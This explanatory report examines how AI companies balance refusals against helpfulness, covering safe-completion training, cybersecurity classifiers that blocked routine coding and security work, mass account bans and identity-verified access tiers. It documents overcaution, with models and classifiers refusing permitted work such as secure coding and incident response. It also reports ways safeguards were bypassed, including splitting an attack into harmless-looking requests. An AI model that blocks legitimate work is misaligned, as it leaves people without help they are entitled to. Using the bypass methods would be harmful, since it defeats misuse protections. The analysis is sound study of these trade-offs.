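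In each case, the model let through a few more harmful requests, but the benefit of answering more benign ones can far outweigh this. López-Ávila and colleagues tested their model on 1,539 pairs of prompts, each with one harmful and one benign prompt on the same topic. After they added the benign counterparts to the training data, the model answered about 443 more of the benign prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more of the harmful ones, a ratio of roughly seven to one. If real traffic had 99 benign requests for every harmful one, the ratio would be nearly 700 to one.

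Paired examples work because the two prompts differ in a way the model can learn. The benign counterpart of the polite email is the same email, so the model has no difference to learn. Before safety training, Lu and colleagues train the model to represent harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful as differently as possible, which reduces K between them. They report less over-refusal and little loss of general ability. But a model has only one representation of a given text, so their method can't separate identical emails either.

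OpenAI has moved away from all-or-nothing refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to consider the safety of its answer instead of guessing the user's intent. The paper gives two wordings of a request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

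Under the new method, a grader gives each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

Suppose a detailed answer to a hacking question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. The overview gets a reward of 0.6 and the detailed answer only 0.2, so the model learns to give the overview. A polite refusal that suggests alternatives can also be rewarded, because the helpfulness score includes indirect help. If the user openly states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse even when the information is harmless.

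OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on sensitive topics. The model trained with safe completions gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and did about as well as the other model on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. Graders judged the intent behind each prompt from its text alone, so they would have labeled the scammer's polite email benign and counted translating it as a success.

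That verdict on the model is right, but it also means safe completions can't stop the scammer. A full translation of the email scores 1 for both helpfulness and safety, and any partial translation useful to the exporter would also be useful to the scam worker. If OpenAI trained the grader to mark such translations as unsafe because banned accounts had requested some of them, the grader would get the same conflicting labels as the model.

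Safe completions are more useful for requests that become dangerous only in their details, such as some of the malware components that banned hackers asked for. ChatGPT's partial answer about the system for monitoring "key persons" was similar. Partial answers can still hinder legitimate users. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested asking the manufacturer, which would slow down a licensed professional. Some related methods don't reduce refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, leaves the decision to refuse unchanged and is meant only to make the refusal more constructive.

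Training on reasons could also keep ordinary requests out of the refusal data, if developers required the reason for each refusal to be based on the request's text. Kim and Kim got their best results when each reason identified what was harmful about the particular request. A reviewer could write such a reason for the forged bar association card or the plan against Japan's prime minister, but not for the polite email. The only true reason to refuse the email is that investigators later tied the account to a scam, which the model could not have known.

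## What blocking by content has cost users of deployed systems

No AI company has said that it trains models to refuse banned users' ordinary requests, so nobody can observe how that would affect the public. The closest commercial example is the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2026 to stop people from hacking with their models. These classifiers judged requests by their content and blocked a good deal of ordinary work.

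The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. A small group of trusted organisations got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the service passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Four categories and a safety margin

In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

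| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits, lateral movement | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a "large fraction" |
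| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, running a network | Allow |

Debugging appears twice, because it is benign for most code and prohibited for malware. A classifier therefore has to identify what the code is for, which is easy if the code encrypts a victim's files and displays a ransom demand, but impossible if the request contains only a snippet of networking code, like the Russian-speaking malware developer's. Anthropic says that whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The text of a request rarely proves either, so Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block such requests for everyone.

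Anthropic knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave what it calls a "safety margin". Classifiers make mistakes, especially on requests close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, so Anthropic starts blocking some way inside the harmless side. A user who finds a trick for getting past the classifier will then often get help only with requests in this margin, not with dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company made the margin much larger for this model than for any earlier one.

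These classifiers don't cover fraud, scams and social engineering without malware, so they were never meant to catch requests like the polite email from the scam compound. Their effects on users are evidence about blocking hackers' requests, but only indirect evidence about blocking those of scammers or propagandists.

### What users ran into

The complaints began before Fable 5. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which it promoted for difficult software engineering. Users filed more than 30 reports of wrongly blocked requests on Claude Code's public issue tracker that month, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register. Users said the filter had stopped prompts in Russian, work in computational structural biology and material for a cybersecurity lab. It also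 blocked some people whom Anthropic had already approved for security work.

Users of Cursor, a code editor that offers several companies' models, also complained. In a forum thread titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, someone replying for Cursor wrote that the blocks came from Anthropic, and that the new model's filters were noticeably stricter than its predecessor's and were producing many false positives on legitimate code. Another thread, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), reports blocks on requests to change a setting from true to false and to write "Hello, world!".

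The user who started that second thread added that the same prompt failed more often the more they repeated it. If so, the words of the prompt can't have been the whole cause. Coding tools usually send files and earlier messages to the model along with each request, and something in those may have set off the filter.

Fable 5 drew complaints within a day. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, TechCrunch) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who runs an IBM team that studies attack methods. She said the model wouldn't even read a blog post if it had some connection to security. SC Media reports that Matt Suiche, a security specialist, triggered the safeguards by asking for secure code. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the service had rerouted routine incident response and forensic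 work to Opus 4.8. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026, The Register) collects complaints about refusals of harmless questions in general.

Anthropic lists secure coding and incident response as benign uses, so it would presumably agree that blocking them was a mistake.

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had similar trouble. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a personal blog, Vaughan counts at least ten substantial complaints on Codex's issue tracker between April and July 2026, from people doing system administration, defensive security and routine maintenance of their own code. Guardian, the component that reviews the agent's actions, started treating ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft after OpenAI released new instructions for it on 9 July. Vaughan thinks the separate classifier for hacking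 reacts to vocabulary regardless of whose system the user is working on, but the main evidence for this is the complaints it would explain.

The most recent episode involves Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) describes a former staff member, Jarred Walton, who was checking software he was developing. Claude Code had done this work without difficulty until 31 October, when it began to refuse. Walton switched to Opus 4.8 and carried on. He suspected a new rule against reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). In July, Anthropic had listed reverse engineering of malware as benign. By October, it warned on the help page for its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which lets security professionals apply for looser filters, that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis for users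 outside the program.

### How often it happened

These complaints don't show how common the problem is. Thirty reports in a month could come from everyone affected or from a tiny fraction of them, since most people who hit a block probably rephrase the request or give up without reporting it. People whose work went smoothly have no reason to post about it.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This overall figure counts every block, including correct ones and those for biology. But threat actors are rare, so most of the affected sessions must have belonged to innocent people. For example, if 4% of sessions trigger a block and one session in 1,000 belongs to a hacker, then 40 of every 1,000 sessions trigger a block, and at least 39 of those belong to other people.

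Anthropic would not count all 39 cases as false positives, because it defines a false positive as a block on harmless content. A professional who asks for an exploit to test a client's network, with the client's permission, has asked for something the classifier is supposed to block. The block still hinders that person's legitimate work, and in the rule for weighing refusals it belongs with the harms to innocent senders.

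The average also doesn't show that some users are blocked more often than others. A forensic analyst like Lee may see several blocks a day, while a novelist may never see one.

The refusal rates in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, look much better. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which replaced Fable 5 in September, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.59% on the claude.ai website. Fable 5.1 refused none through the API and 0.34% on the website. Claude Opus 5, released in July, refused 0.09% through the API and 0.47% on the website, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

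Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in production, so the figures, including the 0.01% refusal rate, cover only what the model itself declines to do. Users were mostly complaining about the classifiers, which is why so many could be annoyed despite that low rate. The figures do show that a developer can train a model to decline most harmful requests and almost no sensitive but acceptable ones. Fable 5.1 avoided giving harmful help in 94.7% of the harmful cases through the API. Like XSTest and OR-Bench, though, the tests don't cover everyday translation or editing.

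Anthropic's test of defensive coding comes closer to what users experienced, because it includes the classifiers. The company sampled real cybersecurity sessions from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many of these each newer model's safeguards would block. Opus 5 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, although its classifiers caught nearly as many harmful examples in a separate test. So at least some of Fable 5's blocks on defensive work did little to stop harmful requests. Fable 5.1 blocked more than Opus 5 but fewer than Fable 5, and Anthropic says it kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at hacking.

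Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1 could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The figure covers all interventions, and part of the fall comes from Anthropic's decision to let everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

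Benchmark scores also give a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce what the model can do. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its usual safeguards, according to Kelly on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. If the whole gap is due to the safeguards, they kept Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos 5.1 could do. Anthropic may have meant to block some of those tasks, and part of the gap could be due to chance.

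### The case for accepting false positives

At launch, Anthropic described the filters as "still stricter than would be ideal" (quoted in CyberScoop) and said it knew some users would find them frustrating.

Anthropic's argument for launching Fable 5 despite its broad blocking is strongest for biology. The model went on sale with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about symptoms and lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model could give people developing biological weapons abilities they could not find anywhere else, and that such people know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic could have delayed the launch until it had a better classifier, but then everyone would have waited weeks or months, including the great majority of users who never ask about biology.

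I find this fairly convincing because the possible harm is so large. Innocent users also lost less than the word "blocked" suggests, because they still got an answer from a weaker model. Someone asking about a blood test, for example, probably lost little.

The weaker model also answers malicious users, so a block prevents only the extra harm they could have done with the stronger one. The stronger model could make the difference between success and failure at a difficult step in making a weapon, but using it for translation would add almost no harm. If a classifier sent the polite email to Opus 4.8, the exporter and the scam worker would both get a good translation. Anthropic's case depends on Fable 5 being dangerous in ways that other models are not, and writing a polite email doesn't require Fable 5.

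The argument is also weaker for some of the cybersecurity blocks. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users because it could not check their nationality. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

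Yet Anthropic had found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If those results are right, blocking this behaviour prevented almost no harm and caused extra interruptions for ordinary programmers. Anthropic probably did gain the government's agreement that it could sell the model again. That agreement may have been worth the interruptions to most of its customers, but it isn't evidence that the blocks prevented attacks.

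### How quickly a company can reverse its mistakes

Companies corrected some of these mistakes within days. OpenAI restored Guardian's old instructions on 13 July, four days after changing them. The programmer Simon Willison explains that Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that, without notifying users, made it less effective at helping them develop advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026) and promised to make the safeguard visible, so that users would know when another model was answering.

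Engineers can change how much a classifier blocks just as quickly, by adjusting the size of the safety margin without retraining anything. But this reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier, which takes longer. For the biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what to block, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it. This took several weeks, and the new classifier reached users on 7 August, about two months after launch. It cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

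A trained refusal is slower to undo than any of these, because undoing it means retraining the main model. It is also harder to make exceptions to. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, so Anthropic can loosen the filters for an approved security team and keep them for everyone else. If the refusals were in the parameters, the company would need either a second model or a reliable way to train the first one to identify users entitled to an exception.

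Mistaken refusals are also harder to find when they come from a model's training than when they come from a classifier. A service can record every time a classifier blocks something, which is presumably how Anthropic knew that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A trained refusal is an ordinary response, so somebody has to search the responses to count refusals, as Campbell and colleagues did with the student defenders' conversations, and vague or half-hearted answers are easy to miss.

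When a company can easily change a model's instructions, a task that worked for users one day may fail the next. Addy Osmani, an Anthropic employee, said in October that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's instructions for Opus 5.5 to discourage it from recreating other people's video games. Some users then complained that it was refusing to work on their own games. Because the refusals came from the instructions and not from training, the company could address them by editing the text. Osmani asked affected users to get in touch and said the company would keep adjusting the wording.

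### From risky requests to ordinary ones

Fable 5's safeguards blocked people who asked for secure code, even though malware and exploits usually differ from ordinary code in ways that a classifier can learn, and Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. A developer who trained a model to refuse the ordinary requests of banned hackers would be targeting debugging and network administration directly, so I expect the model would refuse many more innocent users.

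We can't tell from the complaints about Fable 5 how many more legitimate requests a model would refuse if it were trained to refuse ordinary ones. Anthropic chose an unusually wide safety margin because it feared very serious harm, and a developer worried about scam emails would have less reason to choose one that wide. Some legitimate requests were also blocked because the classifiers were not yet very good, as the improvements over the summer show. But the biology classifier improved by getting better at detecting subtle differences between benign and dual-use questions, which wouldn't help a classifier tell a scammer's email from an identical legitimate one.

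Outside testers have also found requests that even a cautious filter lets through. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported 11 possible successes after about 74 hours of work. In ten of them, the testers split an attack into requests that were each defensive or educational, such as asking for a fix for a flaw or an explanation of a type of vulnerability. These requests did not reveal the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked others that stated it. Four of the ten attempts led to a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

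Anthropic's policy permits all the requests in those ten attempts, and the company expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results by themselves. Blocking such requests would mean refusing to fix or explain vulnerabilities, and that help is much of what defenders need. Anthropic allowed these requests even though it had chosen a wide margin for this model.

The same system card introduces a test for influence operations that includes ordinary tasks such as debugging code, editing copy and organising data. A simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose, and the model fails if it gives even partial help with that purpose. Developers could also train on such conversations because they contain evidence of harm, unlike the polite email.

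## Acting against the account: bans, identity checks and their errors

A ban blocks all of a threat actor's requests, however ordinary, without affecting other users. After OpenAI banned the accounts that were translating comments for the fraudulent job scheme, everyone else could still have comments translated between Urdu and English. This works even though the scam worker's email and the exporter's are identical, as long as the company has found the right account.

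Actor-level enforcement can also grant access. A company can block a risky kind of request for the public but allow it for people who have verified their identity, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do for computer security. Ordinary requests, such as translating an email, don't need approval under these programmes either.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

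| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In between, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025.

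Few of these bans can have followed an investigation like the ones in the disruption reports. Anthropic banned more than two million accounts in 2025, while its study of hackers includes 832 from roughly the same period. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations and signing up from a country the company doesn't serve among the reasons for a ban. Someone banned for the second reason may have done nothing harmful. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 11.4 million were threat actors.

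It doesn't explain the increase either. The 2025 editions mention only violations of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 editions add the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. A broader definition might account for some of the growth during 2025, but it can't explain the jump in 2026, because the January edition already used the broader wording.

About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each of the last two periods, but their success rate tripled. Either Anthropic made more mistakes or it became more willing to admit them. Wrongful bans probably far outnumber the 42,000 reversals, since some people will have given up or switched to a competitor instead of appealing. If one wrongly banned person in five appealed, and all those appeals succeeded, there were 210,000 wrongful bans, or 1.8% of all bans.

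OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page has figures on government data requests and child safety, but no headline count of bans or appeals. OpenAI also files data under the EU's Digital Services Act, but according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the filing counts warnings to users as suspensions, so it doesn't reliably show how many people lost their accounts.

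A fault on 5 June led OpenAI to suspend some accounts by mistake, and it restored them in under three hours, according to a notice preserved in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). Three weeks later, another fault incorrectly cancelled a small number of users' subscriptions, which OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) records as resolved after about ten hours.

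Some users waited longer. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella asked why the company was rejecting appeals without explanation when a bug had deactivated accounts the week before. The reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts, and told anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. An appeal is a weak safeguard if the person or program reviewing it relies on the same faulty record.

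Users in the EU have somewhat better protection because they can challenge certain decisions by complaining formally to the company and then going to an out-of-court settlement body. ChatGPT also came under stricter EU rules in August 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* reports that these rules require OpenAI, among other things, to assess risks to users' fundamental rights.

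### A wrongful ban compared with a wrongful refusal

A banned user loses the whole service, perhaps including a subscription and a tool they need for work, until an appeal succeeds, whereas a refused user loses only one answer and can immediately rephrase the request or try another service. Anthropic limits the damage a little by letting people on its individual plans export their data after a ban.

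Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a wrongful ban costs someone $500 and a wrongful refusal costs 10 cents. One wrongful ban then does as much damage as 5,000 wrongful refusals. The hypothetical rule that refused 5% of innocent translation requests would turn away about 500,000 a day, doing as much damage as 100 wrongful bans. Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day in the first half of 2026. The $500 figure and the translation service are invented, but the comparison suggests that mass banning can cost innocent people about as much as a fairly bad refusal rule.

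Bans that follow an investigation are much rarer and rest on much better evidence. The earlier rule for weighing a refusal also applies to them, where h is the harm prevented by closing a malicious account and c is the harm done by closing an innocent one.

If investigators are 99% sure and c is $500, a ban is worthwhile once it prevents about $5 of harm on average. Even a 1 in 100 chance of stopping a $5,000 theft is enough, since that prevents $50 on average. If an automated system bans people when it is only 50% sure, h has to exceed $500. When one sender in 10,000 is malicious, h has to exceed about $1,000 to justify refusing a translation request, even though a refusal costs an innocent person much less than a ban. Bans are attractive because p can be very high after somebody has read an account's history and checked it against outside evidence.

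A wrongful ban is also easier to correct than a wrongful refusal by a trained model. A successful appeal restores the banned person's account, but someone the model wrongly refuses has no decision to appeal, and the model will keep refusing everyone who asks for the same thing until the developer retrains it.

### Users who come back

Closing an account doesn't stop its user from opening another. OpenAI first reported on "Stop News", the Russian operation that posted pro-Russian videos about Africa, in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described a new set of banned accounts that had been writing for the same supposed news outlets in Africa and Britain.

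But the operators asked ChatGPT for far fewer images than before, and the French agency VIGINUM found that the use of AI-generated images had fallen drastically since Meta and OpenAI published reports on the operation. The operators had moved towards video, made with other companies' tools. So the ban and the publicity seem to have disrupted the operation without ending it. OpenAI also lowered its estimate of the operation's reach, because the partnerships with British websites that had made it look influential turned out to be fictional.

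Bans have even less effect on someone who never intended to keep the account. The Russian-speaking developer who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation would have lost nothing of value when OpenAI closed one.

Threat actors can also move to another company's model, and many already use several. Companies try to limit this by sharing indicators, technical traces that others can search for, such as the internet addresses an attacker connects from. Anthropic published indicators for several cases in its September 2026 report, including identifiers for Telegram groups, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this was appropriate.

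Sharing information between companies probably works better against hackers than against scammers or propagandists who only want text. Hackers need servers and malware, which take some effort to replace, while a scam worker who only translates messages may leave little more than an email address. If one company wrongly names an account holder as a threat actor and others rely on its judgement, that person could also lose access to several services at once.

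### When the account belongs to a victim

Companies that build software on Claude receive an API key, a secret code their programs send with every request so that Anthropic knows which account to charge. Anthropic reported in September that people it suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters had stolen such keys while breaking into several organisations.

They used one of the keys for about three weeks. During that time, they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued to attack a non-profit they had already breached. One of them also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards. All of this appeared in Anthropic's records as the activity of the company that owned the key. Anthropic's investigators had to work out that the account holder was a victim.

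If Anthropic had banned the account, it would have cut off a customer that had already suffered a break-in, and the attackers would still have had other stolen keys to use. Cancelling the key and issuing a new one does much less harm to the owner.

The case also shows a problem with using investigators' labels as training data. If a developer marked everything sent from that account during the three weeks as malicious, the labels would also cover any requests that the owner's own staff or software sent with the same key. A model trained on those labels would be trained to refuse those requests too.

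Attackers have good reason to keep using stolen keys, which save them money as well as hiding them. One politically motivated hacker, whose targets included European political parties and media, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with the owners' own. Another group took keys for several companies' models from a single AI vendor. To tell the attacker from the owner, a company has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed.

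### How OpenAI widened access

OpenAI started its main verification programme as a pilot in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone asking a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The person may want to fix the code or break into a system that runs it. OpenAI said that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions had made honest security work harder. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce interruptions, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models. Everyone still had to follow OpenAI's policies, which prohibit stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

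In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work, for customers who gave further proof that they were defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

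OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how widely to give access to their models. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened the programme to vetted American government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. Sasha Baker, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said the company should not be the only one deciding who gets access, and that small organisations needed protection as much as the biggest firms. At the time, Anthropic was releasing its Mythos model to a closely controlled group, arguing that a slower approach was safer.

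By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how each handled the same kind of work. When asked for code to demonstrate a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or offered safer alternatives, such as a tool for checking whether a system was affected. When a verified defender made the same request in the same words, GPT-5.5 wrote the code. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would then try the attack on a live system. OpenAI said it still blocked verified users from malicious activity such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

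In August, the company reorganised access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model without the usual classifiers, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for attack research. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the share of advanced hacking requests completed at each tier in an internal test. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red users, completed 95.0%.

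So removing the classifiers made almost no difference on this test. Nearly all the remaining refusals came from the model's own training, which OpenAI could not switch off for a particular account, so it had to train another model. Its previous attempt, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had still refused often enough for researchers to complain, and completed only 57.3% of the requests. The test consists of requests that OpenAI wants to refuse for most people, so the low figures aren't errors in themselves, but they show how hard it is to make exceptions to trained refusals.

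The latest model in the series, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that only a few Red customers could use it at first, with the rest to follow over the next few weeks. Google's similar Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking.

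OpenAI controls its tiers through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with hardware security keys. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, and by default accepts API requests only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

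### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic replaced the single level in its Cyber Verification Program with three in October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
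| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration, description of the work | The same, plus evidence of the team's standing and stricter security | The same, plus authority to test such systems and an in-depth review with the US government |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

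Individuals need a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team Access might submit testers' professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier job. It must also declare that it runs background checks and uses devices it controls.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with biology. Some approved users will still run into mistaken blocks, which Anthropic says it is working to reduce.

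These checks establish who someone is and, in the higher tiers, whether they do security work professionally. They are much weaker evidence of what the person will do next. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group that ran scheduled agents to collect documents were university students, and one of them had been an intern at a security company. Another attacker claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws, from two of the firms they had broken into and extorted. A criminal with that kind of experience might look like a good applicant.

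Criminals can also attack the verification itself. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that set up fake verification pages, had people complete a real identity check through them, and took over the verified sessions. The group used this method against other services, and it tried repeatedly to get an unreleased Claude model but failed. Both companies require stronger login security from approved users, presumably because a verified account is more valuable to thieves when it can do more.

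### Who is left out

Verification is sometimes very easy to pass. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes how Max Justicz, a robotics entrepreneur who researches security as a hobby, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw that could have let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, and the maintainers fixed it. A stricter process might have excluded him, but a licence photo is fairly weak evidence that someone is trustworthy.

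Anthropic's higher tiers are stricter and exclude more people. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however experienced they are, while OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Red. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. However, most security work falls under Defense Access, which individuals can get, and everyday secure coding doesn't require approval.

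A two-week wait is too long for a firm responding to a break-in, though a firm planning a test next month can tolerate it. Anthropic said in October that high demand was making Red Team reviews take longer than that. While applicants wait, it gives them a lower tier if they qualify for one. Defense Access covers incident response, so the delay mostly affects people who test systems by attacking them.

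Specialized Access may disadvantage foreign applicants, because a power company in Brazil or India might hesitate to describe its weaknesses in an application that the US government will help review. People in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve can't apply for anything. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and elsewhere. That would help organisations that lack money, but not those that an AI company won't serve or approve.

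Privacy is also a serious problem for customers whose contracts forbid suppliers to store their data. Anthropic requires approved users to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption. OpenAI warned in April that customers whose data it doesn't keep might get only limited access to its permissive models. Identity checks happen only occasionally, so without records neither company could tell if someone later stole an account or started using it to attack strangers. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which may satisfy some of them.

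Fernholz also reports that security professionals complain more broadly that attackers can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed while defenders wait for permission. OpenAI puts the number of professionals in Daybreak only in the thousands.

### Identity checks for translation

Verification suits penetration testing because the owner of a computer system can authorise a test, and a professional tester can show a contract. Translating a polite email needs no authorisation, so there is no equivalent document to check. The exporter in Lahore could prove their name and perhaps that their company exists, but a scam worker could also prove their name, and scammers who invented six law firms could presumably invent an export company.

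Daybreak also has only thousands of members, while ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If an identity check took a dollar's worth of each user's time, checking them all would cost more than $1.2 billion, before counting the expense of running the checks or the damage if somebody stole the documents. A dissident who wants a letter translated may also have good reasons not to give a passport to a foreign company, and many people have no suitable document.

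The one real benefit of universal checks would be to make bans harder to evade. A propagandist who had to produce a new identity document after each ban couldn't open accounts as freely as the "Stop News" operators apparently did. But North Korean IT workers already use false identities to get hired, and thieves sell access to other people's AI accounts. The checks would probably stop careless scammers but have much less effect on governments and organised criminals.

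Combining identity checks with refusal training would be even worse. A developer that trained its main model to refuse translations and then wanted to exempt verified exporters would face the same difficulty OpenAI did with hacking requests, and might have to train a second model for those exporters.

A company could instead ask for identification only from accounts that already look suspicious. Suppose an account has a 1 in 100 chance of belonging to a threat actor, and a wrongful ban costs $500. By the earlier rule, a ban is worthwhile only if it would avert at least $49,500 of harm when the account does belong to a threat actor. If an identity check costs an innocent user $5 of time and worry, the threshold for requesting one is only $495. A check would avert less harm than a ban because some threat actors would pass, but an innocent user who passed would keep the account.

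## Detecting patterns across many requests

A company that wants to ask only suspicious accounts for identification must first find them. Ordinary requests can help, because a set of requests can be unusual even when each one is common. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a buyer for Russian government and defence customers who used Claude to look up suppliers, prepare tender documents and request quotes. These tasks all seemed "individually mundane", but the account's history also contained briefings to a director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

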